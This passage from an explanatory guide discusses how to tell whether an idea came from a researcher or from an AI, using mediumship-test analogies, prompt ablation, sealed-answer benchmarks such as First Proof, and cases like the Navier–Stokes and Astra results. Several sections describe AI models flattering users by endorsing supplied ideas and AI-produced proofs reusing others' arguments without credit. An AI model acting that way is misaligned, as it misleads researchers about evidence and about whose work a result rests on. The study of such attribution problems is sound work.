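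For their own test in *Testing alleged mediumship*, O'Keeffe and Wiseman (2005) had five professional mediums each give a reading for each of five sitters. *Assessing the Content of Advice from Practitioners Claiming Paranormal Ability* (O'Keeffe, 2004) gives the details. The sitter sat in a separate soundproofed room and heard nothing, and the experimenter with the medium never knew who the sitter was. Afterwards, each sitter rated how well each of the 1,165 statements from the 25 readings fitted them, without knowing which were meant for them.

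If the readings contained no information about the intended sitter, sitters should have given their own readings about a fifth of the 21,188 points, or 4,238. They gave them 4,130. Randomly matching readings to sitters would score at least that high about 70 per cent of the time. *Testing mediums* (Jarrett, 2005) adds that some statements, mostly general ones such as "Yes, a relative. Is it a man?", got high ratings whoever they were for. Such statements had inflated the scores in earlier studies. Here they raised sitters' ratings of other people's readings as well as their own, so they gave the mediums no advantage.

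A blind judge can still pick up small clues. If a medium mentions having just had lunch, a sitter who came in the afternoon may recognise the reading, so O'Keeffe rotated the sitters' time slots from day to day. In an earlier test, a psychic gave readings from rings that four men and a woman had carried for a month. Only one reading contained the word "lady", and all four men ranked it last. The five sitters in the test of mediums were all men between 25 and 30, so a reference to a sitter's sex could not show which reading was his.

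### Taking the idea out of the prompt

A complete transcript shows who first mentioned the grazers without an experiment. Tests are useful when part of the record is missing, when people disagree about whether a question was a hint, or when someone says the model would have thought of the idea anyway.

Prompt ablation means running the model again with the user's idea removed from the prompt, to see whether the idea still appears. On the lake example it takes four steps:

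1. The researcher writes down what will count as the idea. "Salt reduces the animals that eat algae, so the algae multiply" counts, but "salt harms the ecosystem" does not. Deciding this after reading the answers would be drawing the target around the arrow.
2. Someone removes the idea from everything the model will see, including files and earlier replies. What remains is "Algal blooms in a lake follow heavy road salting by about two years. What might explain this?"
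3. The researcher runs the original prompt and the shortened one 30 times each, in new sessions with the same model and settings.
4. A colleague who doesn't know which prompt produced which answer marks whether the idea is there.

Suppose the grazers never appear in the 30 runs of the shortened prompt. If the model had a probability p of naming them in each run, the chance of 30 misses would be (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

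p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095,

so 0 appearances in 30 put the rate below about 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They don't show that the rate is zero. An idea that turns up in one answer in 20 would still be missing from all 30 runs about a fifth of the time. Getting the limit down to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs.

Suppose instead that the grazers appear in 12 of the 30 runs. The estimated rate is then 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 23 to 59. The model can evidently reach the idea without the researcher's help, but this doesn't show that it did so in the original session, where the idea was already in the question. Someone working out what the model could have achieved alone would need a figure like this 40 per cent.

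The rate also depends on how much the prompt asks for. A model asked to list ten causes will name the grazers more often than one asked for a single cause, so the shortened prompt should request the same kind of answer as the original.

Testing a hint takes more runs than testing a whole idea. In one version of the lake conversation, the model proposed phosphorus only after the researcher asked, "could it be something in the bottom water?" Suppose phosphorus appears in 20 of 30 runs with that question and 14 of 30 with a neutral one, such as "what else could it be?" The difference is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 25 points, so the hint may have made no difference. With 150 runs of each kind at the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 11 points, making the hint's effect clear.

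Ablation works less well late in a long conversation. Changing the researcher's first message also changes the model's reply, so the researcher's next message may respond to something the model didn't write in the rerun. The simplest remedy is to rerun the conversation only up to the point where the disputed idea first appeared. To test anything later, somebody has to hold a new conversation.

### Putting a different idea in

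Removing the user's idea is like hiding the picture from the facilitator in a test of facilitated communication. Idea substitution is like showing the two people different pictures. The user supplies a rival idea, and the test checks whether the model returns the rival instead and endorses it as warmly as the original.

The rival explanation could be that salt makes fine particles clump and sink, so more light reaches the algae. Suppose the researcher's light readings have ruled this out for the lake, but the prompt doesn't mention those readings. The table shows one possible set of results, with invented numbers.

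| Idea in the prompt | Answers that mention the grazers | Answers that call the supplied idea plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Salt kills the grazers | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| None | 12 of 30 | n/a |
| Salt makes the water clearer | 4 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The middle column shows that the model's answer largely depends on what the user suggests. The model can suggest the grazers, but it seldom does when the user has pointed it towards something else. In the last column, the model endorses the wrong idea almost as often as the right one, so its endorsement should barely raise the researcher's confidence.

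A model can respond with similar warmth to both ideas without flattering the user. If it hasn't seen the light readings, it has no reason to reject the rival, and "plausible" may only mean that the idea isn't absurd. A test for flattery needs a rival that the model could recognise as wrong, like the altered theorems in *BrokenMath*. It also needs more than one rival, since a single one may happen to sound better or worse than the original. Hyman's reversed palm readings were a rough version of this test.

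### An operator who can't help

Someone who knows the answer can unintentionally steer a model to it by asking again until the right reply appears. An uninformed operator, who runs the session without knowing the answer, avoids this problem. In the lake example, the operator could be a colleague from another department who receives only the description of the blooms.

The user may not know the answer, but that isn't always enough to show that an idea came from the AI. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own mathematical research in *First Proof*. They had solved all ten but kept the proofs off the internet, and the answers they posted stayed encrypted until 13 February. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions on an AI system.

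OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They also asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI judged five of the proofs likely to be correct, and acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

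The staff could help without having the official answers, because a mathematician can often recognise a promising argument. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of proving something in one attempt, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A person who can recognise a correct proof can therefore make the model's success rate seem to be 67 per cent just by choosing which attempt to submit.

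OpenAI's staff may not have supplied the ideas, but an outsider can't tell how much they contributed. OpenAI was also not the only participant. The Harvard Mathematics Department's account of the experiment says it could be hard to tell how much the AI had done and how much was due to mathematicians "guiding or coaxing it". Abouzaid and colleagues had avoided this problem in their own trial runs by asking each question only once.

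An uninformed operator therefore also needs a script. The colleague could send the description of the blooms, then a fixed follow-up such as "Which explanation is most likely, and why?", and keep the first complete answer. The script prevents the colleague from reacting to a good guess, which is how clients of cold readers reveal information about themselves.

### Unpublished problems with sealed answers

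The First Proof organisers applied the same controls to later rounds. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe running the systems themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human input. They gave the solutions random animal names so that the referees didn't know which system had written which.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
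| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Human help | Not verified | None | None |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Expert referees, double-blind | Expert referees, double-blind |
| Best system | No official score | 6 of 10 solved | 9 of 10 solved |

The June score comes from *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), and the October score from First Proof (2026). In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved seven problems in a direct test, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system. Both the problems and the scoring changed after June, so the rise is not a reliable measure of progress. For that reason, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds.

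In these tests, no user hinted at the solution or chose among the answers, and nobody had published the proof. Any correct proof a system produced must therefore have come from the question, the existing literature and the system's own work.

Much of what an AI contributes can come from published work. In the June round, three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the proof of a similar result from an earlier paper by the problem's author. Several solutions reused the paper's terms and labels (B, T, D and H) without citing it. The referees also described a proof about stochastic equations that impressed them and took a different route from the human solution. That proof is a much better candidate for a new step by the model. A test that recorded only whether the proofs were correct would not have distinguished the two cases.

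First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that in October, referees gave each solution separate scores for correctness and for crediting earlier work. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. The best system, ProofCouncil, which is built on several models including Astra, had adequate citations in seven.

The problems came from people. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that their experiment covers only the last and best-specified stage of mathematical research, after someone has found the question and the framework for it. The lake researcher's observation of a two-year gap belongs to an earlier stage. A sealed-answer test also shows only what a system can do alone. If a mathematician says that Astra found a lemma for them, these results make the claim more believable, but they can't confirm what happened in that conversation.

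### Sealed notes and blind judges

Users can seal their own ideas too. Before the first message, the lake researcher could write down every explanation they had considered, however vague, and leave the list with a colleague. Anyone could then check a later claim that the researcher had suspected the sediment all along. In the June round of First Proof, the people who contributed problems similarly registered a description of each proof's strategy and novelty in advance.

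A sealed record has to be short to be useful. If a researcher lists 50 possible causes, the list will include nearly anything the model proposes, so it would be better to allow only five and have the researcher say how likely each one is. An idea missing from the list may still have been the researcher's, since people don't write down everything they half suspect.

The notes also have to be kept from the model. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that when the developers of a system called Ansatz ran it on the October problems, they left out the contributors' registered statements so that the intended answer would not appear in any session.

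Judges who don't know who wrote what can then compare the finished page on "the trophic release framework" with its possible sources. First, someone splits the page into separate ideas and rewrites each one in plain words. The judges then receive the researcher's sealed notes, the answers from the ablation runs, and decoys, such as other ecologists' notes about the same blooms, and decide which of these contain each idea. The decoys serve the same purpose as the readings meant for other sitters. If the judges find the page's ideas in a stranger's notes as often as in the researcher's, a match with the researcher's notes is weak evidence that the ideas came from the researcher.

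When the page is split into ideas, an idea restated in six ways, such as the one about grazing, should count once. O'Keeffe gives the example of a dead uncle with a tattooed arm, a moustache and a limp. He treated such a description as one statement, because presenting it in overlapping pieces would have inflated the ratings. The rewriting should also remove the phrase "delayed trophic release", which would reveal the source, just as "lady" did.

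Small matching tests prove little unless the result is nearly perfect. Suppose five researchers each discuss the same blooms with a model, and a judge tries to match the five finished pages to the five sets of sealed notes. A judge who guesses will get at least three right in 11 of the 120 possible pairings, or about 9 per cent of the time. Only a perfect match, with a probability of 1 in 120, would meet the usual 5 per cent standard. Rating every page against every set of notes, as the sitters did with their readings, makes better use of a small sample.

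### What spoils the tests

Account memory is the easiest problem to overlook. If the researcher runs the ablation from their usual account, the model may have access to earlier chats about the grazers, and the idea's 12 appearances in 30 runs could all be reflections of those chats. The runs should use a separate account or a direct connection to the model, with no memory, files or custom instructions. Providers may also keep what people type. Abouzaid and colleagues switched off data sharing before their first trial runs, but noted that Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the June round, they asked contributors not to enter their problems into AI systems unless the provider retained nothing.

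Web search can bring the idea back through another route, for example if the researcher has described it in a conference abstract. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems checked proofs from First Proof with web search switched on. To prevent this kind of leak, the researchers blocked the First Proof website and the code-sharing site GitHub, where the referees' reports might be found, and then audited the list of sites the systems had visited. A result found through search can also be mistaken for a new one. Scientific American reports that one proof from the company Axiom Math turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result.

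Controlled tests can't remove what a model learned in training. The effects of road salt on grazing animals have been in print for years, so a model that names the grazers in an ablation run may be recalling them rather than working them out. Unpublished problems avoid this until someone publishes the answers. Repeating First Proof's October test is still fair if the model's training ended before the answers came out on 14 October and it can't search the web. A model trained later may have learned the solutions.

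Companies also replace their models. If the researcher tests a conversation from the spring on a model released in the autumn, the newer model may suggest the grazers when the older one would not have. First Proof records the exact models it tests and publishes the prompts and logs. Any user can do this on a smaller scale by saving the model's full name and settings with the transcript. If the old version is no longer available, an ablation can show only what the newer model would do.

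Even after someone tries to remove the answer from a question, the wording can still reveal part of it. The tenth question in First Proof's February round asked how "an iterative preconditioned conjugate gradient linear solver" could solve a certain problem more efficiently. This named the method and left the system to work out the details. In the lake example, "How does road salt affect the food web?" doesn't mention grazers, but it directs the model to feeding relationships.

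Such hints are hard for the researcher to notice, because the connection seems obvious to anyone who already has the idea. A safer method is to give the raw observations to three people who don't know the explanation and have each write a prompt. If the grazers appear in 12 of 30 runs, and all 12 come from the same person's prompt, that prompt probably contains a hint.

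## What do documented research cases show about who had the idea?

Most discoveries that people make with an AI have no sealed notes, blind judges or reruns. Outsiders must judge what the people contributed from a paper, an announcement and perhaps a prompt. That contribution can range from a nearly complete hypothesis to a question copied from a list of open problems.

### Labelling results by autonomy

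In early 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind who had built a mathematics agent called Aletheia proposed standard labels for mathematical results involving AI. In *Towards autonomous mathematics research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues grade autonomy and novelty separately. A result can be primarily human with some help from AI, a collaboration, or essentially autonomous, and its novelty can range from negligible to a landmark breakthrough. An agent that solves a trivial problem unaided therefore scores high on autonomy and low on novelty.

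They also proposed a human–AI interaction card, a short record of the main exchanges between the people and the AI, published with the result. The card is more useful than the label for finding out whose idea something was, because the label covers a whole paper. If the lake researcher published the grazing and phosphorus explanations together, the label "collaboration" would be correct but wouldn't show that the researcher and the model had each supplied one. A card could list the researcher's question about grazers and the model's suggestion about phosphorus separately.

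One of Aletheia's results shows what the top label means. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the team asked Aletheia to calculate certain quantities called eigenweights for all the classical groups (standard families of symmetries). People chose the problem, but by that account the agent did everything from building the theory to the final calculations. The bibliography of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists T. Feng as the only author of the eigenweights paper. Someone who saw only that entry would credit Feng with mathematics that, according to *Lectures*, the agent worked out.

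Other scales use "autonomy" differently. The highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine learning researchers, is "AI as Research Associate". The researcher arrives with an idea, which may be an intuition, some partial results or just a well-posed question, and writes a plan that includes promising directions. The agent then works for hours or days while the researcher checks in from time to time. On the DeepMind scale, most such projects would be collaborations. An agent can work unsupervised for a long time on a central idea that the user supplied on the first day.

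A card also depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in. In the public track of First Proof, the experiment with unpublished mathematical problems, anyone may submit an AI-assisted proof, but they must attach the complete transcript and a record of the resources used, according to aichats in *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*. A reader can then check the transcript for hints that the submitter forgot or didn't recognise as hints.

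### When the researchers had most of the answer

Google's AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating agents announced in February 2025, drew attention for matching an unpublished discovery. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA come to be in many different species of bacteria, and found that they take tails from a wide range of viruses. The co-scientist proposed the same explanation within days. New Scientist then reported that the team had given the system a 2023 paper of theirs that already described these pieces of DNA taking viral tails.

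The answer was unpublished and the system hadn't seen it, so it did more than reflect the user's ideas back. But the files supplied with the question contained a large part of the answer, and the remaining step was to extend the borrowing to more kinds of virus.

The division of labour is easier to see in a physics case from early 2026. The Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger and his colleagues were studying gluons, the particles that carry the force binding atomic nuclei together. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely each outcome is when particles interact, and they had sometimes presumed that one kind of gluon amplitude could not exist. Strominger's group had a conjecture about this amplitude but had stalled trying to prove it. They then worked with ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and an in-house system that can work on a problem for 12 hours.

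A research roundup by Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, describes a pattern in which humans identify the problem and models simplify and generalise. The model found a compact formula behind complicated expressions. According to the roundup, the main result is that the amplitude isn't zero, and the paper would have been interesting even without the formula. But the formula made further work possible, including calculations for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

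So the physicists had the idea that the amplitude existed, and the simple formula was largely the model's. Saying that the AI discovered the amplitude would give it too much credit, but calling it a calculator would probably give it too little, since finding the pattern is often the hard part. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that at one moment he "felt like I was working with a creative person", but added that this was "all psychological". That is about the right weight to give the feeling, since a person can have it whether their partner contributes a great deal or nothing at all.

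### An idea credited to GPT-5

The physicist Steve Hsu announced that the journal Physics Letters B had accepted an article, and he credited GPT-5 with the original idea behind it. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, examined the article and concluded that it was wrong. Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes Oppenheim as saying that AI is now "contributing incorrect ideas to published physics papers".

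Commenters on Woit's post disagree about how bad the error is. One objects that the article sets out to show one thing but uses criteria for another. A second thinks Woit's word for it, "nonsense", is harsher than Oppenheim intended.

The quality of the physics has no bearing on who had the idea, since either the model or the user could have contributed a wrong one. According to the commenter Gary Ruben, the acknowledgements in the journal article mention only peripheral uses of AI, while Hsu explains in a separate paper that the model generated the research direction. If the separate paper is right, someone who read only the article would give GPT-5 too little credit. Woit mentions that some people thought Hsu should have made the model a co-author.

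The second paper may also be wrong, even if Hsu is being honest. Users misremember their own ideas as the AI's and the AI's as their own, and a physicist who has thought about a subject for years can suggest a direction in a question without noticing. Woit adds that Hsu is an AI entrepreneur and so has an interest in the claim that AI can do theoretical physics. That interest is a reason to ask for the conversation, but it isn't evidence of what the conversation contains. If the idea first appeared in a reply to a neutral question, Hsu's account would be well supported.

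### Steering ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether, under these equations, the speed of a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI system proved that it can.

Early reports made the human part sound tiny. Scientific American's first article, drawing on a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, had OpenAI finishing the job "with a single prompt". The company's own account, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes much more:

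1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems.
2. They gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Versions A and B ask for a proof that the fluid stays smooth, and versions C and D for a proof that it can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier problems, about frictionless fluids, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the frictionless solution in their prompts.
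4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on to the others.

The successful group had around 10,000 agents and received guidance of this kind. It reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started.

By this account, no person typed a mathematical idea of their own. The second step can't have revealed the answer, because the agents collectively received every version of the question. The third and fourth steps are harder to classify. Everything that staff passed on came from the agents, but someone decided that the frictionless result made Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, and Codex and its users chose which insights were worth spreading. Such choices can contribute a lot of information even when the person choosing adds no idea. The result falls somewhere between "collaboration" and "essentially autonomous",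 and the DeepMind labels have no category for people acting as managers.

The most bitter argument about this proof is over where its approach came from. The proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. Most experts leave that force out of the equations because they assume it makes no difference, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Over several years, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked out how the force might make the equations break down. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up their method with the help of several language models, and on 15 August they proved that frictionless fluids can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about their approach and then concentrated on forcing. OpenAI accepts that a rumour prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or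 agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public.

A rumour can be a hint. A team that learns that the fluid can break down can stop spending half its effort trying to prove that the fluid stays smooth. Even hearing only that somebody has solved the problem helps, since it suggests that existing methods are enough.

But the agents had other ways to arrive at forcing. The official wording of versions C and D includes the force, so any group working on those would have seen it. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. And the system's own solution for frictionless fluids used no outside force, which suggests that it could find breakdowns without forcing. OpenAI also points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. This is evidence against copying a proof but much weaker evidence against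 borrowing an approach, since two people can follow the same hint to different proofs.

Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI wrote on 8 September that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the next day the company told the New York Times it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months had influenced the system in any way. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the pair's roughly year-long work. Buckmaster says that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data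 and that he isn't accusing anyone.

No public evidence shows that the drafts reached the model. But the possibility matters in other cases too, because it would defeat most methods of tracing an idea. If a model learned an idea from one customer's chats and offered it to another, the second customer's transcript wouldn't show where the idea came from. Removing ideas from the second customer's prompt wouldn't reveal the source either, because the model would already have learned the idea.

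OpenAI's offer to recognise the pair's priority is weak evidence that it took the allegation seriously, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats it as a sign of that. By OpenAI's account, it made the offer after its proof had passed verification on 6 September, and Buckmaster didn't publish his statement until late on the 7th. The company could equally have made the offer because it believed that the pair had got there first.

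Both sides agree the pair deserve credit for their own theorem, and Buckmaster insists the key ideas belong to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine traces the story back further, to a 2013 result about fluid in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. Córdoba remembers that result as the first really serious claim of a breakdown. The direction OpenAI's agents took therefore built on earlier work, whoever gave it to them.

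### One prompt for each problem

OpenAI's staff had much less room to contribute to the results the company released in October 2026. An unreleased model produced results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt.

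A single prompt can still contain the whole idea, as the lake researcher's question about grazers did, but that is unlikely here because there were so many problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI put about 4,000 problems to the model. These were open problems across most areas of mathematics, and it is very unlikely that anyone could write a useful hint for each one. The prompts very probably contained little more than the problem and some standard instructions.

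That inference would be easy to check if all the prompts were public, but OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, the strongest evidence is the company's description of its procedure and how unlikely it is that people gave the model hints for so many proofs.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained the day after the release that OpenAI had explained almost nothing about that procedure. He asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He also objected that nobody knew the failure rate. Leech and colleagues report 372 successes in about 4,000 attempts, which puts it at roughly 91 per cent. Whether the model used Lean matters for understanding what the technology can do, but it matters less for dividing credit,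 because rejecting faulty steps doesn't add a user's idea to the proof.

People could also have contributed by selecting the results, because someone or something had to separate 372 results from more than 3,600 failures. A computer could do most of this for the 42 per cent of results that came with a complete Lean proof. People or other AI systems had to judge the rest, and their judgement wasn't perfect, as OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and 14 others needed repairs. Recognising a correct proof that the model has already written takes work, but it doesn't supply the argument.

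People had posed these problems, often decades earlier, and had established that they were worth solving. People also supplied the problems in smaller cases. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reports that the software engineer Neel Somani pasted a problem into ChatGPT and returned 15 minutes later to a full solution, which he then formalised and checked. If he pasted only the problem, as he describes, the solution can't have been his own idea reflected back.

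An unusual route to a result is another clue to who had the idea. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points at equal distances needed a difficult construction in many dimensions. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that even the few people who looked for a counterexample would have been unlikely to follow such a tedious path without some sign of success. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks that AIs have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters". If hardly any expert would have tried the route, an expert is less likely to have suggested it in a prompt.

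The best evidence that a model isn't returning the questioner's idea comes from answers the questioner thought were wrong. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from other physicists, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, given one prompt per problem, agreed with the physicists' solutions nearly 90 per cent of the time. Raju's team then showed the model the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong.

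The request assumed that Astra had made a mistake, and a sycophantic model would have found one in its own work. Astra replied that the errors were in the human solutions, and it was right on all but one problem, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admits he wrote one of the faulty solutions. He didn't have the correct answer, so he can't have passed it to the model, even unknowingly.

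### Ideas from other people's papers

An idea that didn't come from the user may still have come from the published literature. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems posed by Erdős that a well-known website listed as open. The site's owner, Thomas Bloom, had listed them as open because he didn't know of any solution, but the solutions were already in print. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, and its users had mistaken the results for new discoveries.

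Aletheia's developers guarded against this when they ran their agent on 700 of the Erdős problems listed as open. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, AI first checked the candidate solutions and searched the literature, and human experts then judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new. The experts confirmed four autonomous solutions that no one seemed to have recorded before. That number is small, but it is much more believable than a larger one without the checks.

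A proof that is new as a whole but has borrowed parts is harder to judge. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra. According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's ordinary prices, and people then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the same model's help. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results rested on recent work by others.

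One OpenAI manuscript improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in a space of a thousand or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator, which the manuscript presented as original. Miller says this was deliberate and points to research misconduct. OpenAI is at fault for the missing citation, but models can also reuse published work without anyone intending it.

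The other result showed that at least one mathematical group is not sofic, which means roughly that simpler groups cannot approximate it. Astra's key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". If nobody had combined these ideas before, the combination was a new step by the model, even though the ideas came from people. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the ideas in their paper. The press release was worse, because it claimed that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI has since corrected it.

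The same complaint arose over a more famous problem, proving that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the force that gluons carry, and showing that it is mathematically sound is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians checked OpenAI's submission. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that it passed the committee's tests, but that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". Even if a user had overseen every step of that proof and sworn that none of the ideas were theirs, the AI would not have deserved all the credit.

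### Where the cases fall

The table sorts these cases by how much the people working with the AI supplied. The labels in the last column are estimates based on the public accounts, except the label for the eigenweights, which DeepMind's researchers present as autonomous work. The scale was designed for mathematics, so the labels are rougher for the other sciences.

| Case | What the people supplied | What the AI supplied | Label |
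|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA (AI co-scientist) | The question and a paper with much of the answer | The link to a wider range of viruses, which the team had already found | Primarily human |
| Gluon amplitude | The problem and the claim that the amplitude exists | A simple general formula | Collaboration |
| Hsu's physics article | Unclear without the conversation | The research direction, by Hsu's account | Collaboration, if he is right |
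| Navier–Stokes | The choice of problems, and guidance drawn from the agents' own results | The proof | Between collaboration and essentially autonomous |
| Eigenweights | The problem | The theory and the calculations | Essentially autonomous |
| OpenAI's October results | The problem, usually in one prompt | The proof | Essentially autonomous |

The table leaves out the Yang–Mills proof because the committee's findings concern the theorem and its debt to earlier work, and don't show what OpenAI's staff put in the prompts. For the other cases, each label is only as reliable as the account it is based on. OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes effort in enough detail for readers to see the steering and argue about it. If the company had published only the first prompt, the same proof would have looked essentially autonomous.

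The last column also doesn't show whether an idea drew on other people's papers. The co-scientist's suggestion and Astra's packing argument both drew on earlier human work, but the label reflects this only for the co-scientist, because its users had supplied the paper.

### What a correct proof settles

Douglas and colleagues treat the computer's check of a formal proof as the easy part. They write that the hard question for a problem like Yang–Mills is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November, they said they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

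A simpler example shows how this can happen. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could verify a correct proof that this is true of every even number up to a billion, but it would not report an error if someone wrongly announced that as a proof of the whole conjecture. Leech and colleagues gave a similar caution about the October results. They wrote a few days after the release, when nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

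Once people have made that comparison, a correct proof establishes that the result holds, but not who had the idea. Suppose a mathematician and a model have worked on a lemma together, and a colleague thinks either is equally likely to have had the key idea. Lean is just as likely to accept the proof whichever of them had the idea, so the colleague should still put the chances at 50:50.

The history of the work is better evidence of where an idea came from. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge access to all the prompts it had used. Dated prompts could show when its staff first directed agents towards forcing and whether the agents had already arrived at it, but not what the staff had heard before writing the prompts.

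## How should AI research assistance be evaluated?

"The AI helped me find it" may mean that the model could have found it alone, that the researcher got further with the model than without it, or that the researcher remembers the idea as the model's. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own kind of study. For example, working out who had the idea behind one result doesn't tell a laboratory whether its researchers should use a model.

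| Question | Suitable study | In the lake example |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model have the idea alone? | Problems with sealed answers, or reruns without the user's idea | How often does the model suggest phosphorus when it hears only about the blooms? |
| Does a researcher do better with the model? | A randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use it | Do ecologists with the model explain more blooms correctly than ecologists without it? |
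| Can the researcher tell whose idea it was? | A comparison of the researcher's later account with sealed notes and the transcript | Does the researcher remember putting the grazers in the question? |

A model might suggest phosphorus in every run and make no difference to ecologists who would have looked it up anyway. Another might never contribute an idea of its own but save them weeks of programming. In both cases, the ecologists could be wrong afterwards about who thought of what.

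### What a testimonial is worth

The value of a user's word depends on how often users say the same thing when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users say "the AI thought of it" in 90 per cent of cases where it did and 30 per cent of cases where it did not. Suppose also that, before hearing from the user, we put the chance that the AI thought of it at 20 per cent. Afterwards, the chance is

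(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

Of 100 ideas, 20 are the AI's, and users credit it with 18 of them. Users also credit it with 24 of the other 80, so only 18 of the 42 ideas credited to the AI are its own. When a user credits the AI with an idea, the chance that the idea was the AI's rises from 20% to about 43%, which is still less than half.

Collecting more testimonials of the same kind doesn't help, because a thousand ideas would produce 420 of them and 240 would be wrong. Better records would help. If users wrongly credited the AI with only 5 per cent of their own ideas, a testimonial would raise the chance that an idea came from the AI to 82 per cent. Evidence about the model would help as much. If tests of the model alone had justified a starting chance of 60 per cent, the original testimonial would also raise it to 82 per cent.

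Real users may be less reliable than the invented ones. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had written the sentence themselves acknowledged the chatbot's help with the idea only 38 per cent of the time. Using 38 per cent instead of 90 lowers the result to 24 per cent, hardly more than the starting chance of 20 per cent.

### Feeling helped and being helped

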